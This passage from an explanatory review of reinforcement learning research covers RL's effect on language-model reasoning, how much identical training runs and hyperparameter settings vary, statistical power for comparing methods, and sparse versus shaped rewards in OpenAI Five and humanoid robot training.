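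Both results make sense if the effect of RL depends on how hard the problems are for the model. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) tested this with artificial problems, which let the researchers control what the model had been trained on before RL. RL extended the range of solvable problems only when pretraining had left room for improvement and the RL problems were at the edge of what the model could do.

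*IsoCompute Playbook* (Cheng, Xie and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest of the 2026 experiments, which used three starting models and about 120,000 hours of computing on high-end chips. The researchers had one model try each mathematics problem 16 times, and classed a problem as easy if the model succeeded on 30 to 60 per cent of attempts and as hard if it succeeded at most once. Then they varied how many answers per problem the models wrote during training. On easy problems, writing more answers mostly made the models more consistent at what they could already solve. On hard problems, it uncovered rare successes and increased the number of problems that the models could solve at least once.

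The formula for useless groups explains why. At a success rate of 0.1 per cent, 98 per cent of groups of 16 contain no success, compared with 60 per cent of groups of 512. Raising the group size further, to as much as 2,048, brought no improvement over 512. These experiments mainly compare training runs with different group sizes, so they do not directly overturn the finding that starting models do better at large k, but they do contradict the idea that RL can only sharpen.

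Another way to reach hard problems is to work up to them from easier ones. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues, against Yue and colleagues, that RL can go beyond the starting model if training follows a curriculum, a planned order of problems. The arithmetic of groups supports this. If practice on easier problems raises the success rate on a harder one from 1 to 20 per cent, the share of useful groups of five rises from 5 to 67 per cent.

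The narrowing that Yue and colleagues observed may come more from the training algorithm than from RL in general. In *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, Huang, Xu and Li (2026) studied long runs of GRPO and several variants on two families of models. Accuracy improved at first, then dropped abruptly. They proved that, under typical settings, these algorithms tend to concentrate on a single way of solving each problem, although good accuracy across many problems requires several. The usual penalty for moving away from a reference model cannot always prevent this.

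To keep more methods in use, Huang and colleagues had another language model write short descriptions of different approaches to each training problem, without calculations or answers. The model being trained tried every approach, and an extra term in the objective kept any one from displacing the others. Accuracy stayed stable, and its final level was up to 13.4 percentage points higher than that of strong alternatives. The result suggests that much of the narrowing is avoidable, but the descriptions are also a kind of hint, given in the question instead of the reward.

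The evidence suggests that RL that rewards only the final outcome mainly makes a model more reliable on problems it already solves fairly often. It also suggests that this kind of RL can extend the range of problems the model can solve, when the problems are hard but still within reach, the training is long enough and the model keeps exploring different approaches.

### Has the hand-work only moved?

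Sceptics can accept all of this and still argue that pretraining has only moved the designer's work. They say people now put the same knowledge into the pretraining data, the supervised examples that come before RL, and the choice of problems.

DeepSeek's report supports the point about pretraining. Its base model was trained on a large amount of mathematics and code, including many worked solutions. Some of the web pages also contained answers written by OpenAI's models, so the base model may have learned indirectly from stronger systems. *DeepSeek-R1* says that pretraining on this data enabled the model to produce plausible solutions, from which RL could select the good ones. The data contains a great deal of human knowledge, but nobody wrote it to help an agent with a particular task. A shaped reward for stacking blocks is useful for little else, whereas the same pretrained model can start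 on algebra, programming or chemistry.

The supervised examples are closer to the old hand-work. For R1, human annotators rewrote some of R1-Zero's reasoning in a natural, conversational style. A language model used these as patterns for thousands more, and people checked the results. DeepSeek did this mainly to make the model pleasant to use, because R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. The scores bear this out:

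| | R1-Zero | After the first supervised examples | Final R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 77.9% | 59.0% | 79.8% |
| IF-Eval (following instructions) | 46.6% | 71.7% | 83.3% |

The first examples made the model much better at following instructions, but it was still well behind R1-Zero in mathematics until further training closed the gap. DeepSeek also added a reward for the share of words in the right language, and kept it despite a slight drop in performance because people preferred the result. The large model could therefore learn to reason without hand-made examples, but needed them to reason in a way that suited its users.

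Smaller models seem to depend more on supervised examples and dense rewards. Yue and colleagues note that open-source projects in programming and visual reasoning usually start RL from a model that has already had supervised training, because starting from the base model is unstable and less effective. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, a book about training on one or a few graphics processors, advises readers to begin with supervised examples and to add partial credit if the reward stays at zero. Partial credit is a dense reward, so adding it brings back some of the shaping that pretraining was supposed to replace.

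Choosing the problems also takes work. DeepSeek assembled about 26,000 mathematics problems, 17,000 programming problems, 22,000 science questions and 15,000 logic puzzles, all with answers that a program could check. It left out mathematical proofs because their correctness was too hard to determine. For writing and other tasks without a reliable check, it relied on human-annotated examples and used RL with learned reward models for only a few hundred steps.

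Training on problems of the wrong difficulty wastes most of the computing, where difficulty is measured by how often the particular model succeeds rather than by how hard people find the problem. The best training settings also depend on difficulty. Cheng and colleagues got the best results on easy problems with a bonus for varied output and a penalty for drifting from the starting model. On hard problems, both made training unstable, and the models did better without them. A developer who changes the model or the problems may therefore have to sort the problems by difficulty again and adjust the settings.

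Unlike reward shaping, this sorting requires no insight into the solutions. A program can let the model try each problem 16 times, count the successes and repeat the test as the model improves. During training, developers can also discard groups of attempts that all score the same, as a GRPO variant called DAPO does. This approach runs into difficulty when too few problems are within the model's reach. Verma found that RL on a model with 14 billion parameters could be made stable but did not teach it to fix bugs across whole software projects. Verma then turned to distillation from a stronger model.

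## How much identical training runs still differ

Pessimists about deep RL and their critics agree that it has often been unstable, but they disagree about whether the instability is inherent in learning by trial and error or comes from particular algorithms and settings that researchers could replace. If it is inherent, identical training runs should differ widely under every algorithm. Otherwise, some algorithms should show almost no such variation.

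### Why five seeds were not enough

Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, gave the best-known early warning that the random seed alone can change results. They trained ten agents on HalfCheetah with TRPO, a forerunner of PPO, changing only the seed, and averaged the learning curves in two groups of five. The two averages differed so much that a standard statistical test gave p = 0.0016, as if the groups had used different algorithms. At the time, some papers compared algorithms on fewer than five runs each, and some reported only the best few runs.

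There are 126 ways to split ten runs into two groups of five, and a few of those splits will look significant by chance. The experiment therefore shows that results from five seeds can be misleading, but it doesn't measure how often this happens.

Details other than the seed had effects at least as large. With PPO on HalfCheetah, a network with two layers of 64 units reached an average return of 2,201, while one with layers of 400 and 300 units ended at −1,180. Henderson and colleagues found that each update moved the larger network's policy about 34 times as far, so it probably needed a different learning rate or clipping range. They also ran three public implementations of TRPO with the small network on the same task and got average returns of 1,939, 834 and 205.

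In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021), Agarwal and colleagues recommended better statistics for small numbers of runs. One was the interquartile mean, which leaves out extreme runs by averaging only the middle half of the results. They reported it with a confidence interval, a range that probably contains the true value. This is now one of the most popular ways to report results in deep RL.

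Tanaka and Mahmood point out that such an interval describes the average and doesn't show how much single runs vary. Suppose the scores of individual runs have a standard deviation of 10 points. The uncertainty in their mean (its standard error) is 2 points after 25 runs and 1 point after 100, but the next run is still just as hard to predict. A researcher comparing two algorithms needs the average, while someone who plans to train and use a single robot controller needs to know how much runs vary.

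### One hundred runs per task

Tanaka and Mahmood measured that spread with 100 runs per task for each algorithm. Their main comparison covers 48 simulated robot tasks on which an episode's return can range from 0 to 1,000. They scored each run by its average return over all of training, then expressed the gap between the 5th and 95th percentiles of the 100 scores as a percentage of the possible range. For example, if the 5th-percentile run scored 300 and the 95th-percentile run 700, the spread would be 40 per cent.

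| Algorithm | Training steps | Average spread (21 tasks) | Average median score (48 tasks) | Tasks failed (of 48) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 10 million | 29% | 29% | 26 |
| SAC | 1 million | 20% | 26% | 24 |
| TD-MPC2 | 500,000 | 18% | 41% | 19 |
| TD-MPC | 500,000 | 12% | 40% | 17 |

For comparison, Tanaka and Mahmood trained ordinary image classifiers 100 times each. The spread in these and their other supervised experiments never exceeded 5 per cent, and no run collapsed. The comparison somewhat favours supervised learning, since standard networks do well on such small image collections almost regardless of the details. Even so, the smallest spread among the four RL algorithms was more than twice the largest in the supervised experiments.

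The last column counts the tasks on which even the 95th-percentile run scored below 200. Tanaka and Mahmood left a task out of the spread figures if any of the four algorithms failed on it in this sense, because runs that all fail have nearly equal scores and would look reliable. This removed 27 of the 48 tasks, so the spread figures describe the easier ones. Even TD-MPC, the most consistent algorithm, failed on 17 tasks, or 35 per cent. Some of these failures may reflect slow learning, because a run that masters a task late has a low average over the whole of training. But when Tanaka and Mahmood scored only the last 100,000 steps, the spread was slightly larger for PPO (33 per cent) and SAC (25 per cent), so their runs had not converged by the end.

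Averages can also hide the kind of variation between runs. On the pendulum task where 30 per cent of PPO runs failed, the scores formed separate clusters for success and failure. Suppose 70 of 100 runs score 800 and 30 score 0. The mean is 560 and the standard deviation about 367, usually reported as "560 ± 367", a range of 193 to 927. No run scored 560, and every failed run falls outside the range. Only about a third of the score distributions for PPO and SAC were compatible with the bell curve that this way of reporting assumes.

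Some algorithms vary more between runs than others, which is evidence that much of the variation comes from the training method. TD-MPC had less than half of PPO's spread, with a twentieth of the experience. PPO became more consistent when Tanaka and Mahmood normalised the signals inside its networks, which keeps them from growing or shrinking too far during training. The same change left SAC's variation about the same or increased it.

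Newer and better algorithms are not always more consistent. TD-MPC2 was designed to be more robust across tasks than TD-MPC, but its runs varied more. On five Atari games, Rainbow scored far higher than DQN, and its 5th-percentile runs generally beat DQN's 95th-percentile runs. Yet its spread was only slightly smaller, at 14 per cent compared with 17 per cent for DQN. Researchers have mostly selected algorithms for their average scores, with little sign that this has made individual runs predictable.

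### Sensitivity to settings

Hyperparameters matter more directly than seeds to the debate about general agents. Researchers can deal with an unlucky seed by running the training again, but if an algorithm needs new settings for every task, a person or program has to find them. In *A Method for Evaluating Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Reinforcement Learning*, Adkins, Bowling and White (2024) count 16 user-chosen hyperparameters in DQN and 25 in Rainbow.

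Adkins and colleagues define an algorithm's sensitivity as the amount it gains from separate tuning on each task. They put the scores for all tasks on a common scale, then subtract the average score of the best single setting from the average score with the best setting for each task. For example, an algorithm might have these scores:

| Setting | Task 1 | Task 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.60 |
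| B | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.60 |
| C | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.75 |

With separate tuning, the designer would use A on the first task and B on the second, for an average of 0.95. The best single setting is C, which averages 0.75, so the sensitivity is 0.20.

Adkins and colleagues applied this measure to PPO and several variants in more than 4.3 million training runs on simulated robots. The variants rescale observations, value targets or advantages, and some use techniques from Dreamer, such as the symlog function and division by a range of percentiles. Researchers often recommend such rescaling because it is supposed to make tuning easier. The study found that the variants that raised PPO's tuned score also raised its sensitivity, while the others had little effect. Some reported improvements in algorithms may therefore come from greater reliance on tuning.

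Adkins and colleagues did not directly test Dreamer, which combines these techniques in a very different algorithm and needed little retuning. Their result is also compatible with the finding that normalisation narrowed PPO's spread, because an algorithm can give the same result every time on one task and still need retuning for the next. Tanaka and Mahmood normalised signals inside the network and compared seeds at one setting, while Adkins and colleagues mostly rescaled the learning rule's inputs and compared settings.

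Tuning would take less compute if designers knew which settings to adjust. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026) reports that a few settings usually matter much more than the rest. For VQ-BeT, a method that imitates recorded behaviour, the three most important of 12 hyperparameters typically accounted for about 75 per cent of the total sensitivity, compared with 25 per cent if all 12 had mattered equally. Five values for each of three hyperparameters give 125 combinations to test, compared with about 244 million for all 12.

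The three important settings are not always the same. On 54 Atari games, the learning rate mattered most for every algorithm, but on 57 robot-control tasks, the settings that mattered most varied much more from task to task. A designer who moves to a new kind of task may have to find out again which settings matter.

#### What happens when the data stay fixed

If an agent's own behaviour causes the sensitivity, training it on fixed data should reduce it. *When Are RL Hyperparameters Benign?* (Töpperwien, Mohan and Lindauer, 2026) tested this with offline RL, in which an agent learns from recorded experience and never explores. Simulated robots had to reach goals in mazes. The recordings mixed expert journeys with aimless exploration, and the researchers either kept the mixture constant or improved it in stages to imitate an agent whose data improve as it learns.

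One study compared two algorithms across 128 combinations of settings, with five seeds for each. HIQL bootstraps its value estimates, while QRL learns distances between states without bootstrapping. Both tolerated changes in their settings much better than earlier studies had found for agents that gather their own data. Once about 20 per cent of the data came from experts, QRL performed close to its best across a wide range of settings. HIQL had narrower ranges of good settings, and these shifted during training, so settings that worked well early could work poorly later.

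To find out why, Töpperwien and colleagues checked whether learning about one goal changed the network's weights in the same direction as learning about another. The updates conflicted much more often with HIQL. They conclude that high sensitivity is not inevitable in RL and that bootstrapping amplifies it.

The result supports critics of the inherent view more strongly on value estimates than on exploration, because the largest reduction in sensitivity came with fixed data, which a general agent that learns from its own attempts cannot have. The case against bootstrapping is also incomplete. HIQL and QRL differ in other ways, including network design, and TD-MPC was the most consistent algorithm in Tanaka and Mahmood's comparison even though it bootstraps.

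### Predictable training of language models

GRPO and similar methods have no value network and do not bootstrap. They also start from a trained model, so runs with different seeds begin with the same weights and differ only in things like which answers the model samples. Both facts suggest that RL on language models should be more repeatable, and the best recent measurements support this.

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one high-end processor) on this question. Most of their experiments trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems with verifiable rewards. Every 100 steps, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 1,000 problems that it had not trained on. The share of correct answers followed an S-shaped curve:

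R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / [1 + (C_mid / C)^B]

Here R is the share of correct answers after an amount of computing C, and R₀ is the share at the start. A is the ceiling that R approaches as computing grows without limit. C_mid is the amount of computing needed for half of the possible gain, and B determines how steeply the curve rises.

Suppose a model starts at 0.30 and has a ceiling of 0.60, with C_mid at 2,000 GPU-hours and B at 2. It reaches 0.45 after 2,000 GPU-hours, about 0.58 after 8,000 and about 0.595 after 16,000. The second 8,000 hours improve the score very little, and a developer could have predicted this by fitting the curve at the halfway point.

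Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first half of a run, predicted the second half, and then continued training to check. The predictions were close for their own recipe, ScaleRL, including in a run of 100,000 GPU-hours. They also trained three separate ScaleRL runs and found that the estimated ceiling varied by about ±0.02. Sampling luck in the test can explain only a small part of this variation, since it contributes less than half a percentage point with 16,000 answers per test.

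Predictability also helps developers choose between recipes, because comparing short runs by their latest scores can favor the worse recipe. Small batches of problems scored better at first, but larger batches overtook them and reached a higher ceiling.

Training runs are similarly consistent in programming. In *Correctness vs Efficiency*, Zheng, Chambon and colleagues (2026) trained models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters to solve competition problems. They used three versions of the reward, which differed in the size of the test inputs, and ran each with three seeds. After 6,000 steps, the larger model solved about 62 per cent of the benchmark problems on its first attempt. The standard deviation between seeds was at most 0.5 percentage points for the larger model and about 0.7 to 1.0 points for the smaller one.

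How the models failed varied more between runs. On hard problems, the large model trained with all the tests gave incorrect programs 49.0 per cent of the time, with a standard deviation of 3.3 points. Part of this spread is due to the smaller test, which had only 123 hard problems. But two runs with nearly equal overall scores can still produce models with somewhat different weaknesses.

### A rounding error worth nine points

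One of the choices Khatri and colleagues tested shows that even a small detail can matter. Developers usually train language models with two programs, one that generates answers as fast as possible and one that calculates the updates. Both hold the same weights, but they do the arithmetic differently, and much of it uses 16-bit numbers with only two or three significant digits. As a result, they assign slightly different probabilities to the same token, or piece of text.

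PPO and GRPO divide the training program's probability for a token by the generating program's, so a small difference between the two can distort the update. Suppose the generating program gives a rare token a probability of 0.0010 and the training program gives it 0.0013. The probabilities differ by only 0.0003, but their ratio is 1.3. With the clipping parameter ε at 0.2, the upper limit is 1.2, so the algorithm treats the token as if training had already raised its probability too far. If the token belongs to a successful answer, clipping removes its contribution to the update, even though training has not yet changed the model.

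The developers of the MiniMax-M1 model found that the mismatch was worst in the last layer, which turns the network's output into probabilities, so they calculated that layer with 32-bit numbers in both programs. When Khatri and colleagues made this change to an early version of their recipe, the estimated ceiling rose from 0.52 to 0.61, far more than the variation of ±0.02 between identical runs.

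Pessimists can cite the loss of nine percentage points to rounding as evidence that the method is fragile, while their opponents can reply that the loss had nothing to do with trial and error and disappeared once engineers found the cause. Later experiments fit the second reading better. In the complete ScaleRL recipe, going back to lower precision made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model, apparently because other parts of the recipe already made training less sensitive to the mismatch. Precision still mattered for a larger model.

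Khatri and colleagues tested the other ingredients in the same way, by removing one at a time and training for 16,000 GPU-hours. Most of these versions reached a similar ceiling, though more slowly, so removing a single ingredient rarely breaks the recipe. However, replacing ScaleRL's own loss with the clipped loss from DAPO made the results much more sensitive to the exact clipping range.

### Small models and small tests

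Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) reported much less orderly results in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*. They retested nine finished models trained to reason about mathematics, with 1.5 billion or 7 billion parameters, running each through the same tests 20 times with different seeds. On the two smallest tests, scores typically varied by 5 to 15 percentage points. Running a model on a different computing cluster could change its score by up to 8 points.

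These seeds affected only the test. The models' weights stayed the same, so the variation comes from the random choices a model makes when it writes an answer. The 2024 AIME has just 30 questions, and each is worth 3.3 points. If a model had a 30 per cent chance on every question, luck alone would give its score a standard deviation of

√(0.3 × 0.7 / 30) ≈ 0.084

or 8.4 points. Real exams mix easy and hard questions, which makes the total somewhat steadier.

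The finding still casts doubt on many claims about RL. When Hochlehnert and colleagues averaged ten tests of each model, a popular 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 scored 28.7 per cent on the 2024 AIME, with a standard deviation of 4.8 points. Other groups had trained this model further with RL, but most of the resulting models improved on it by no more than this variation could explain. Open-RS's developers had reported gains of 10 to 15 points for their family of models, but the retest found no significant improvement. Of the RL-trained versions, only DeepScaleR was clearly better across the benchmarks.

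RL brought significant gains to small models that had not been distilled. One 7-billion-parameter model rose from 64.3 to 79.4 per cent on a set of 500 problems, where the variation between tests was below one point. RL added little to models that had already learned from a stronger model's answers, and the standard tests were too small to reveal this.

Hochlehnert and colleagues concluded that the field still lacked a reliable and scalable recipe for RL. ScaleRL partly provides one, using a larger model and far more computing. The two papers' measurements do not conflict, because the ScaleRL paper varied the training seed and used a large test, while Hochlehnert and colleagues varied only the test seed and mostly used small tests.

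### How many runs a claim needs

Henderson and colleagues declined to recommend a fixed number of runs and pointed to power analysis, which calculates how much data a comparison needs. Suppose a researcher trains n agents with an old method and n with a new one. The scores have a standard deviation of σ, and the true improvement is δ. Common practice is to accept a 5 per cent risk of declaring a difference where there is none, and to want an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real one. The number of runs for each method is then approximately

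n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (σ/δ)² ≈ 15.7 × (σ/δ)²

The figure 1.96 comes from the 5 per cent risk and 0.84 from the 80 per cent chance. With a standard deviation of 5 points, detecting a 5-point improvement requires 16 runs of each method (15.7 rounded up), and detecting a 2-point improvement requires about 99. Three runs of each method would reliably detect only improvements of more than 11 points. The true threshold is somewhat higher, because three runs give a poor estimate of the standard deviation.

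Few developers have the compute to do this with language models. At 16,000 GPU-hours per run, comparing two methods with 16 runs each would take 512,000 GPU-hours, more than Khatri and colleagues needed for their whole investigation. A stable recipe needs far fewer runs to detect the same improvement. With a standard deviation of 2 points, the formula gives three runs per method to detect a 5-point improvement and 16 to detect a 2-point improvement.

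Testing each model more than once also reduces the number of training runs needed. Suppose scores vary between training runs with a standard deviation of 2 points, and between tests of the same model with a standard deviation of 5 points. If the researcher tests each model once, the combined standard deviation is √(4 + 25), or about 5.4 points, and detecting a 5-point improvement takes 19 runs of each method. Averaging ten tests per model lowers the combined standard deviation to about 2.5 points, and five runs of each method are enough. Testing usually takes much less computation than training. The researcher still needs several training runs, because repeated tests of one model don't measure how much results vary from one run to the next.

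The formula compares averages, so it can miss the occasional run that collapses. If 30 per cent of runs fail, as with PPO on the pendulum task, three runs will all succeed about 34 per cent of the time. At the usual 95 per cent confidence level, three successes in three runs are compatible with a true failure rate as high as 63 per cent. To show with the same confidence that fewer than one run in ten fails, a researcher would need 29 successes in a row.

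Three runs of ScaleRL or of a 32-billion-parameter model would therefore be weak evidence of reliability on their own. The evidence for ScaleRL is stronger because versions with one ingredient removed also trained steadily, as did larger models and longer runs. Together these results are good evidence that RL can be stable with some recipes, at least for a pretrained model with verifiable rewards. They are much weaker evidence about agents that learn from scratch, where even the most consistent algorithm varied more than twice as much as supervised learning.

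The three ScaleRL runs show how much results vary under a recipe already selected for stability, so they don't show that RL on language models is stable in general. Khatri and colleagues first tested design choices in runs of about 4,000 GPU-hours, because some choices made training unstable beyond that point, and trained longer only with those that had proved stable. Verma describes a search agent that had lost nearly all variety in its words and actions by step 30, and a ranking of models that changed when the test grew from 36 questions to 500. In Verma's view, published results are "the small fraction of runs that worked". If so, nobody can tell from them how many recipes fail before developers find a stable one.

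## Whether agents can learn from outcomes alone

The pessimists assume that, on hard tasks, an agent learns too little from a reward for success, so someone has to shape the reward. How well this holds depends on the field. Agents have learned to play long games from wins and losses, but robots that learn from scratch still train on rewards with many terms. Results for language-model agents conflict.

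### Games: OpenAI Five

Dota 2 is a video game in which two teams of five heroes try to destroy each other's base. OpenAI Five controlled each hero on its team with a copy of the same neural network. It chose about 20,000 actions per hero in a 45-minute game, the approximate length of a Dota 2 game, whereas a game of Go lasts about 150 moves. In April 2019, it beat the reigning world champions 2–0 in a best-of-three match.

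Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, list the rewards that they used in training:

| Event | Reward | Recipient |
|---|---|---|
| Winning the game | 5 | Whole team |
| Damaging the enemy's main building (full health) | 5 | Whole team |
| Destroying a barracks | 6 | Whole team |
| Destroying a tower | 2.25 to 4.5 | Whole team |
| Destroying a shrine | 2.25 | Whole team |
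| Unlocking stronger allied units | 4 | Whole team |
| Gaining an item that revives a dead hero | 5 | Whole team |
| Losing the courier that carries items | −2 | Whole team |
| Dying | −1 | One hero |
| Killing an enemy hero | −0.6 | One hero |
| Landing the last hit on a minor unit | −0.16 | One hero |
| Denying the enemy a last hit | 0.15 | One hero |
| Gaining one unit of gold | 0.006 | One hero |
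| Spending one unit of gold without the courier | 0.0006 | One hero |
| Gaining one point of experience | 0.002 | One hero |
| Regaining full health | 2 | One hero |
| Regaining full mana, which powers spells | 0.75 | One hero |
| Each second in the wrong part of the map | −0.15 | One hero |

The −0.6 reward for killing an enemy only partly offsets the reward for the large amount of gold and experience that a kill brings. The team wrote the list of rewards at the start of the project, using its members' knowledge of the game, and later made only minor changes. Berner and colleagues modelled the list loosely on potential-based shaping, though that method's guarantee does not apply to it.

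They did not phase these rewards out as training went on. The rewards shrank within each game, because heroes become much more powerful over time and the late game would otherwise have dominated learning. The program multiplied every reward except the one for winning or losing by

0.6^(T / 10 minutes)

where T is the time since the game began. After 40 minutes the factor is 0.13, so destroying a barracks brings about 0.8 and winning still brings 5. The program also subtracted the enemy team's average reward from each hero's reward, so that one team could gain only at the other's expense.

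What did change during training was a setting called team spirit, τ, which determines how far heroes share their rewards. A hero with an individual reward ρ receives

(1 − τ)ρ + τ × (team average of ρ)

Suppose one hero earns a reward of 1 and the other four earn nothing. With τ at 0.3, that hero receives 0.76 and each teammate 0.06. With τ at 1, all five receive 0.2. Berner and colleagues started with τ at 0.3 because individual rewards made it easier for heroes to learn basic skills, and raised it to 1 over the project because the final aim was for the team to win.

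#### The test with wins and losses only

Berner and colleagues also ran a small experiment that rewarded the agent only for the result of the game. They measured skill on a scale where random play scores 0, a simple hand-written program about 100 and the version that beat the champions 254. The agent reached 155, so it beat the hand-written program consistently, but it needed much more experience than an agent with the full list of rewards. It played the opening less well and learned to coordinate fights nearer the end of the game.

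This surprised Berner and colleagues. Two years earlier, OpenAI had presented a bot for a simpler one-on-one version of the game, and Irpan (2017) guessed in *Emergency Post Because OpenAI Just Revealed Their Dota 2 1v1 Bot* that its reward was shaped. If the bot was rewarded only for winning or losing, he wrote, "that would be insane". The later test suggests that he was too pessimistic, although a score of 155 is far below champion level and the experiment was too small to show whether more training would have reached that level.

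The agent also needed a different discount factor. The comparison run, which had shaped rewards, used a gamma of 0.9993 per step, which gives most weight to the next three minutes. Frequent rewards allowed the agent to learn a long game despite this short horizon. At that gamma, a win 20,000 steps away is worth less than a millionth of its full value, so an agent with no other reward would have almost nothing to learn from in the opening. The test used a gamma of 0.99996, which leaves the same win with about 45 per cent of its value.

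Self-play helped the agent learn from results alone because, as with AlphaZero, it provided wins to learn from at every level of skill. It also helped that OpenAI could run a huge number of games. According to OpenAI, the full system played 180 years of games against itself every day, or about two million 45-minute games, on 256 graphics processors and 128,000 processor cores.

Outcomes have not always been enough in other games and smaller projects. *FightLadder* (2024), a benchmark of two-player fighting games, reports that standard algorithms could not learn to play well from a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. It added a dense reward chosen to agree with the win rate. *Gym-μRTS* (2021), which aimed to make research on strategy games affordable, used a reward less closely tied to winning. It gave 10 for a win and 4 for each combat unit produced, so producing three units earned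 more than winning.

Designers can also help an agent without changing its reward. In Dota, a powerful monster called Roshan guards a valuable item, and early agents learned never to approach Roshan because they always lost. Berner and colleagues gave Roshan a random amount of health in each training game, so that even a weak team sometimes won the fight. They had also added a penalty for being in the wrong part of the map, because their heroes moved around in one group. When they tested this penalty, they found that it had made little difference.

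### What robots train on now

Gu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *SKATER*, taught a 38-kilogram humanoid robot to move on inline skates without recordings of human skating. The robot pushes both feet outwards and pulls them in again while all the wheels stay on the ground. It trained with PPO in 4,096 simulated copies of the environment, and its reward at each moment was a weighted sum of 22 terms:

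| Purpose | Terms and weights |
|---|---|
| Following commands | Speed 1.8; turning rate 1.2; not having fallen 0.15 |
| Posture | Tilted trunk −2; wrong height −2; head out of position −1; arms −0.4; waist −0.4; ankles −0.2 |
| Skating motion | Feet closer than 0.2 m −2; feet more than 0.5 m apart −5; wheels slipping sideways −0.1; left and right legs matching 0.5 |
| Balance | Wheels of both feet on the ground 0.2; safety margin before tipping 0.5 |
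| Contact | Other body parts touching something −1 |
| Smoothness and wear | Trunk rocking −0.05; joint speed −0.001; joint acceleration −0.00000025; change of action −0.05; energy −0.00002; joints beyond their limits −5 |

A weight's size does not show how much its term matters, because each weight multiplies a different physical quantity. Squared joint accelerations, for instance, are very large numbers.

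The reward terms for the skating motion set limits but do not prescribe a path for the feet. The robot learned the rhythm by itself, completed all ten of its 10-metre trials on surfaces such as tile and gravel, and averaged 2.99 metres per second in fast runs. But Gu and colleagues used a different reward when they replaced the same robot's skates with flat feet to compare skating with walking.

An agent can lack guidance even when it receives a reward at every step. The speed term in this reward is exp(−e²/0.25), where e is the difference from the commanded speed in metres per second. It equals 1 for a perfect match, 0.018 for an error of 1 metre per second and about one ten-millionth for an error of 2, so a robot that is far too slow gains almost no reward by speeding up a little. Elle Miller warns that an agent may never reach the goal if the reward falls too steeply with distance. Gu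 and colleagues avoided large errors at the start by gradually widening the range of commands.

Miller also found that a penalty can make learning harder. A robot hand that lost 10 points for dropping a ball learned less well than one whose episode ended without a penalty, because an agent already loses all its future rewards when an episode ends.

#### Shorter rewards

In *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*, Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025) used fewer than ten reward terms to train humanoid robots to walk, and they note that rewards for this task have often had more than 20. They rewarded the robot for following the commanded speed and direction, lifting its feet to a set height and staying up. Penalties discouraged extreme poses, crossed feet, a tilted trunk and abrupt changes of action, and grew as the robot stayed up for longer. Nearly the same reward worked for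 two humanoid robots and three algorithms. After 15 minutes of training on one graphics processor, the robots could walk on rough ground while being pushed.

The reward had fewer terms but was still not sparse, because the robot received a score for its speed at every step. Rewards with many terms also remain in use. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists 17 weighted terms for humanoid walking, plus a separate reward for safety.

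Another way to simplify a reward is to give the robot a motion to imitate. *Scaling Behavior Foundation Model for Humanoid Robots* (2026) uses a reward with eight terms. Five reward the robot for matching the height, position, rotation and speeds of a reference motion, two penalize abrupt actions and joints beyond their limits, and one rewards survival. A designer who wants a different movement can change the reference and keep the reward, so this approach generalizes across movements much better than a reward written for skating.

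Designers still adjust this kind of reward, however. *REACH* (2026), a system for crawling through confined spaces, uses a similar reward for changing posture but adds a term for keeping the head about half a metre high. The term applies only between steps 110 and 149 of the motion.

A detailed reward can also fail if the algorithm handles it badly. In *Learning Humanoid Standing-up Control across Diverse Postures*, Huang, Ren and colleagues (2025) trained a humanoid robot to stand up from the ground, a platform, a wall or a slope. They divided the movement into three stages by the height of the robot's body, with different rewards at each stage. They also grouped the rewards into four kinds, for completing the task, style, smoothness and staying upright afterwards, and gave each group its own value function. The robot succeeded in 94.2 to 99.8 per cent of trials, depending on the surface.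 When they used one value function for all the rewards, it failed every trial.

Early in training, an artificial force also helped the robot by pulling it upwards once its trunk was nearly vertical. The force shrank as the robot learned to hold its height. Like Roshan's random health, the force made success more likely without adding a reward.

#### Sparse rewards with a head start

Robots rewarded only for success can learn tasks if people help them. In *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Luo, Xu and colleagues trained physical robot arms on tasks such as assembling parts. An image classifier gave a reward of 1 when the task looked complete and 0 otherwise. People first demonstrated each task 20 to 30 times, then took over during training when the robot was having trouble. The arms reached near-perfect success rates after one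 to two and a half hours of training.

Starting from a pretrained policy can reduce the need for demonstrations. SimpleVLA-RL, a 2025 system, starts from a model trained on recordings from many robots to turn images and instructions into movements. After further training on a single demonstration per task, this model completed 17.3 per cent of a set of long simulated tasks. GRPO with a reward only for completion raised this to 91.7 per cent. But when the starting model never succeeded, RL did not improve it.

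These results support the view that prior knowledge can replace shaping, but someone has to demonstrate roughly the right behaviour. A person can demonstrate arm movements by guiding the robot by hand. Gu and colleagues had no such demonstrations for their skating robot, which has smaller wheels than ordinary skates and a body that moves differently from a human's.

*RoboScape-R* (Tang, Shang and colleagues, 2025) uses recordings to produce the reward itself. A world model takes the first camera image and a written instruction and generates a picture of the finished task. The robot earns a dense reward based on how closely its current view resembles that picture, and a further reward when a second world model predicts that the task is complete. Tang and colleagues report an average improvement of 37.5 per cent over other training methods in unfamiliar scenes. Nobody had to write a reward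 for each task, but the world models learned from more than 300,000 recorded attempts at four simple tasks, including pushing and pulling objects.

### Partial credit for a small search agent

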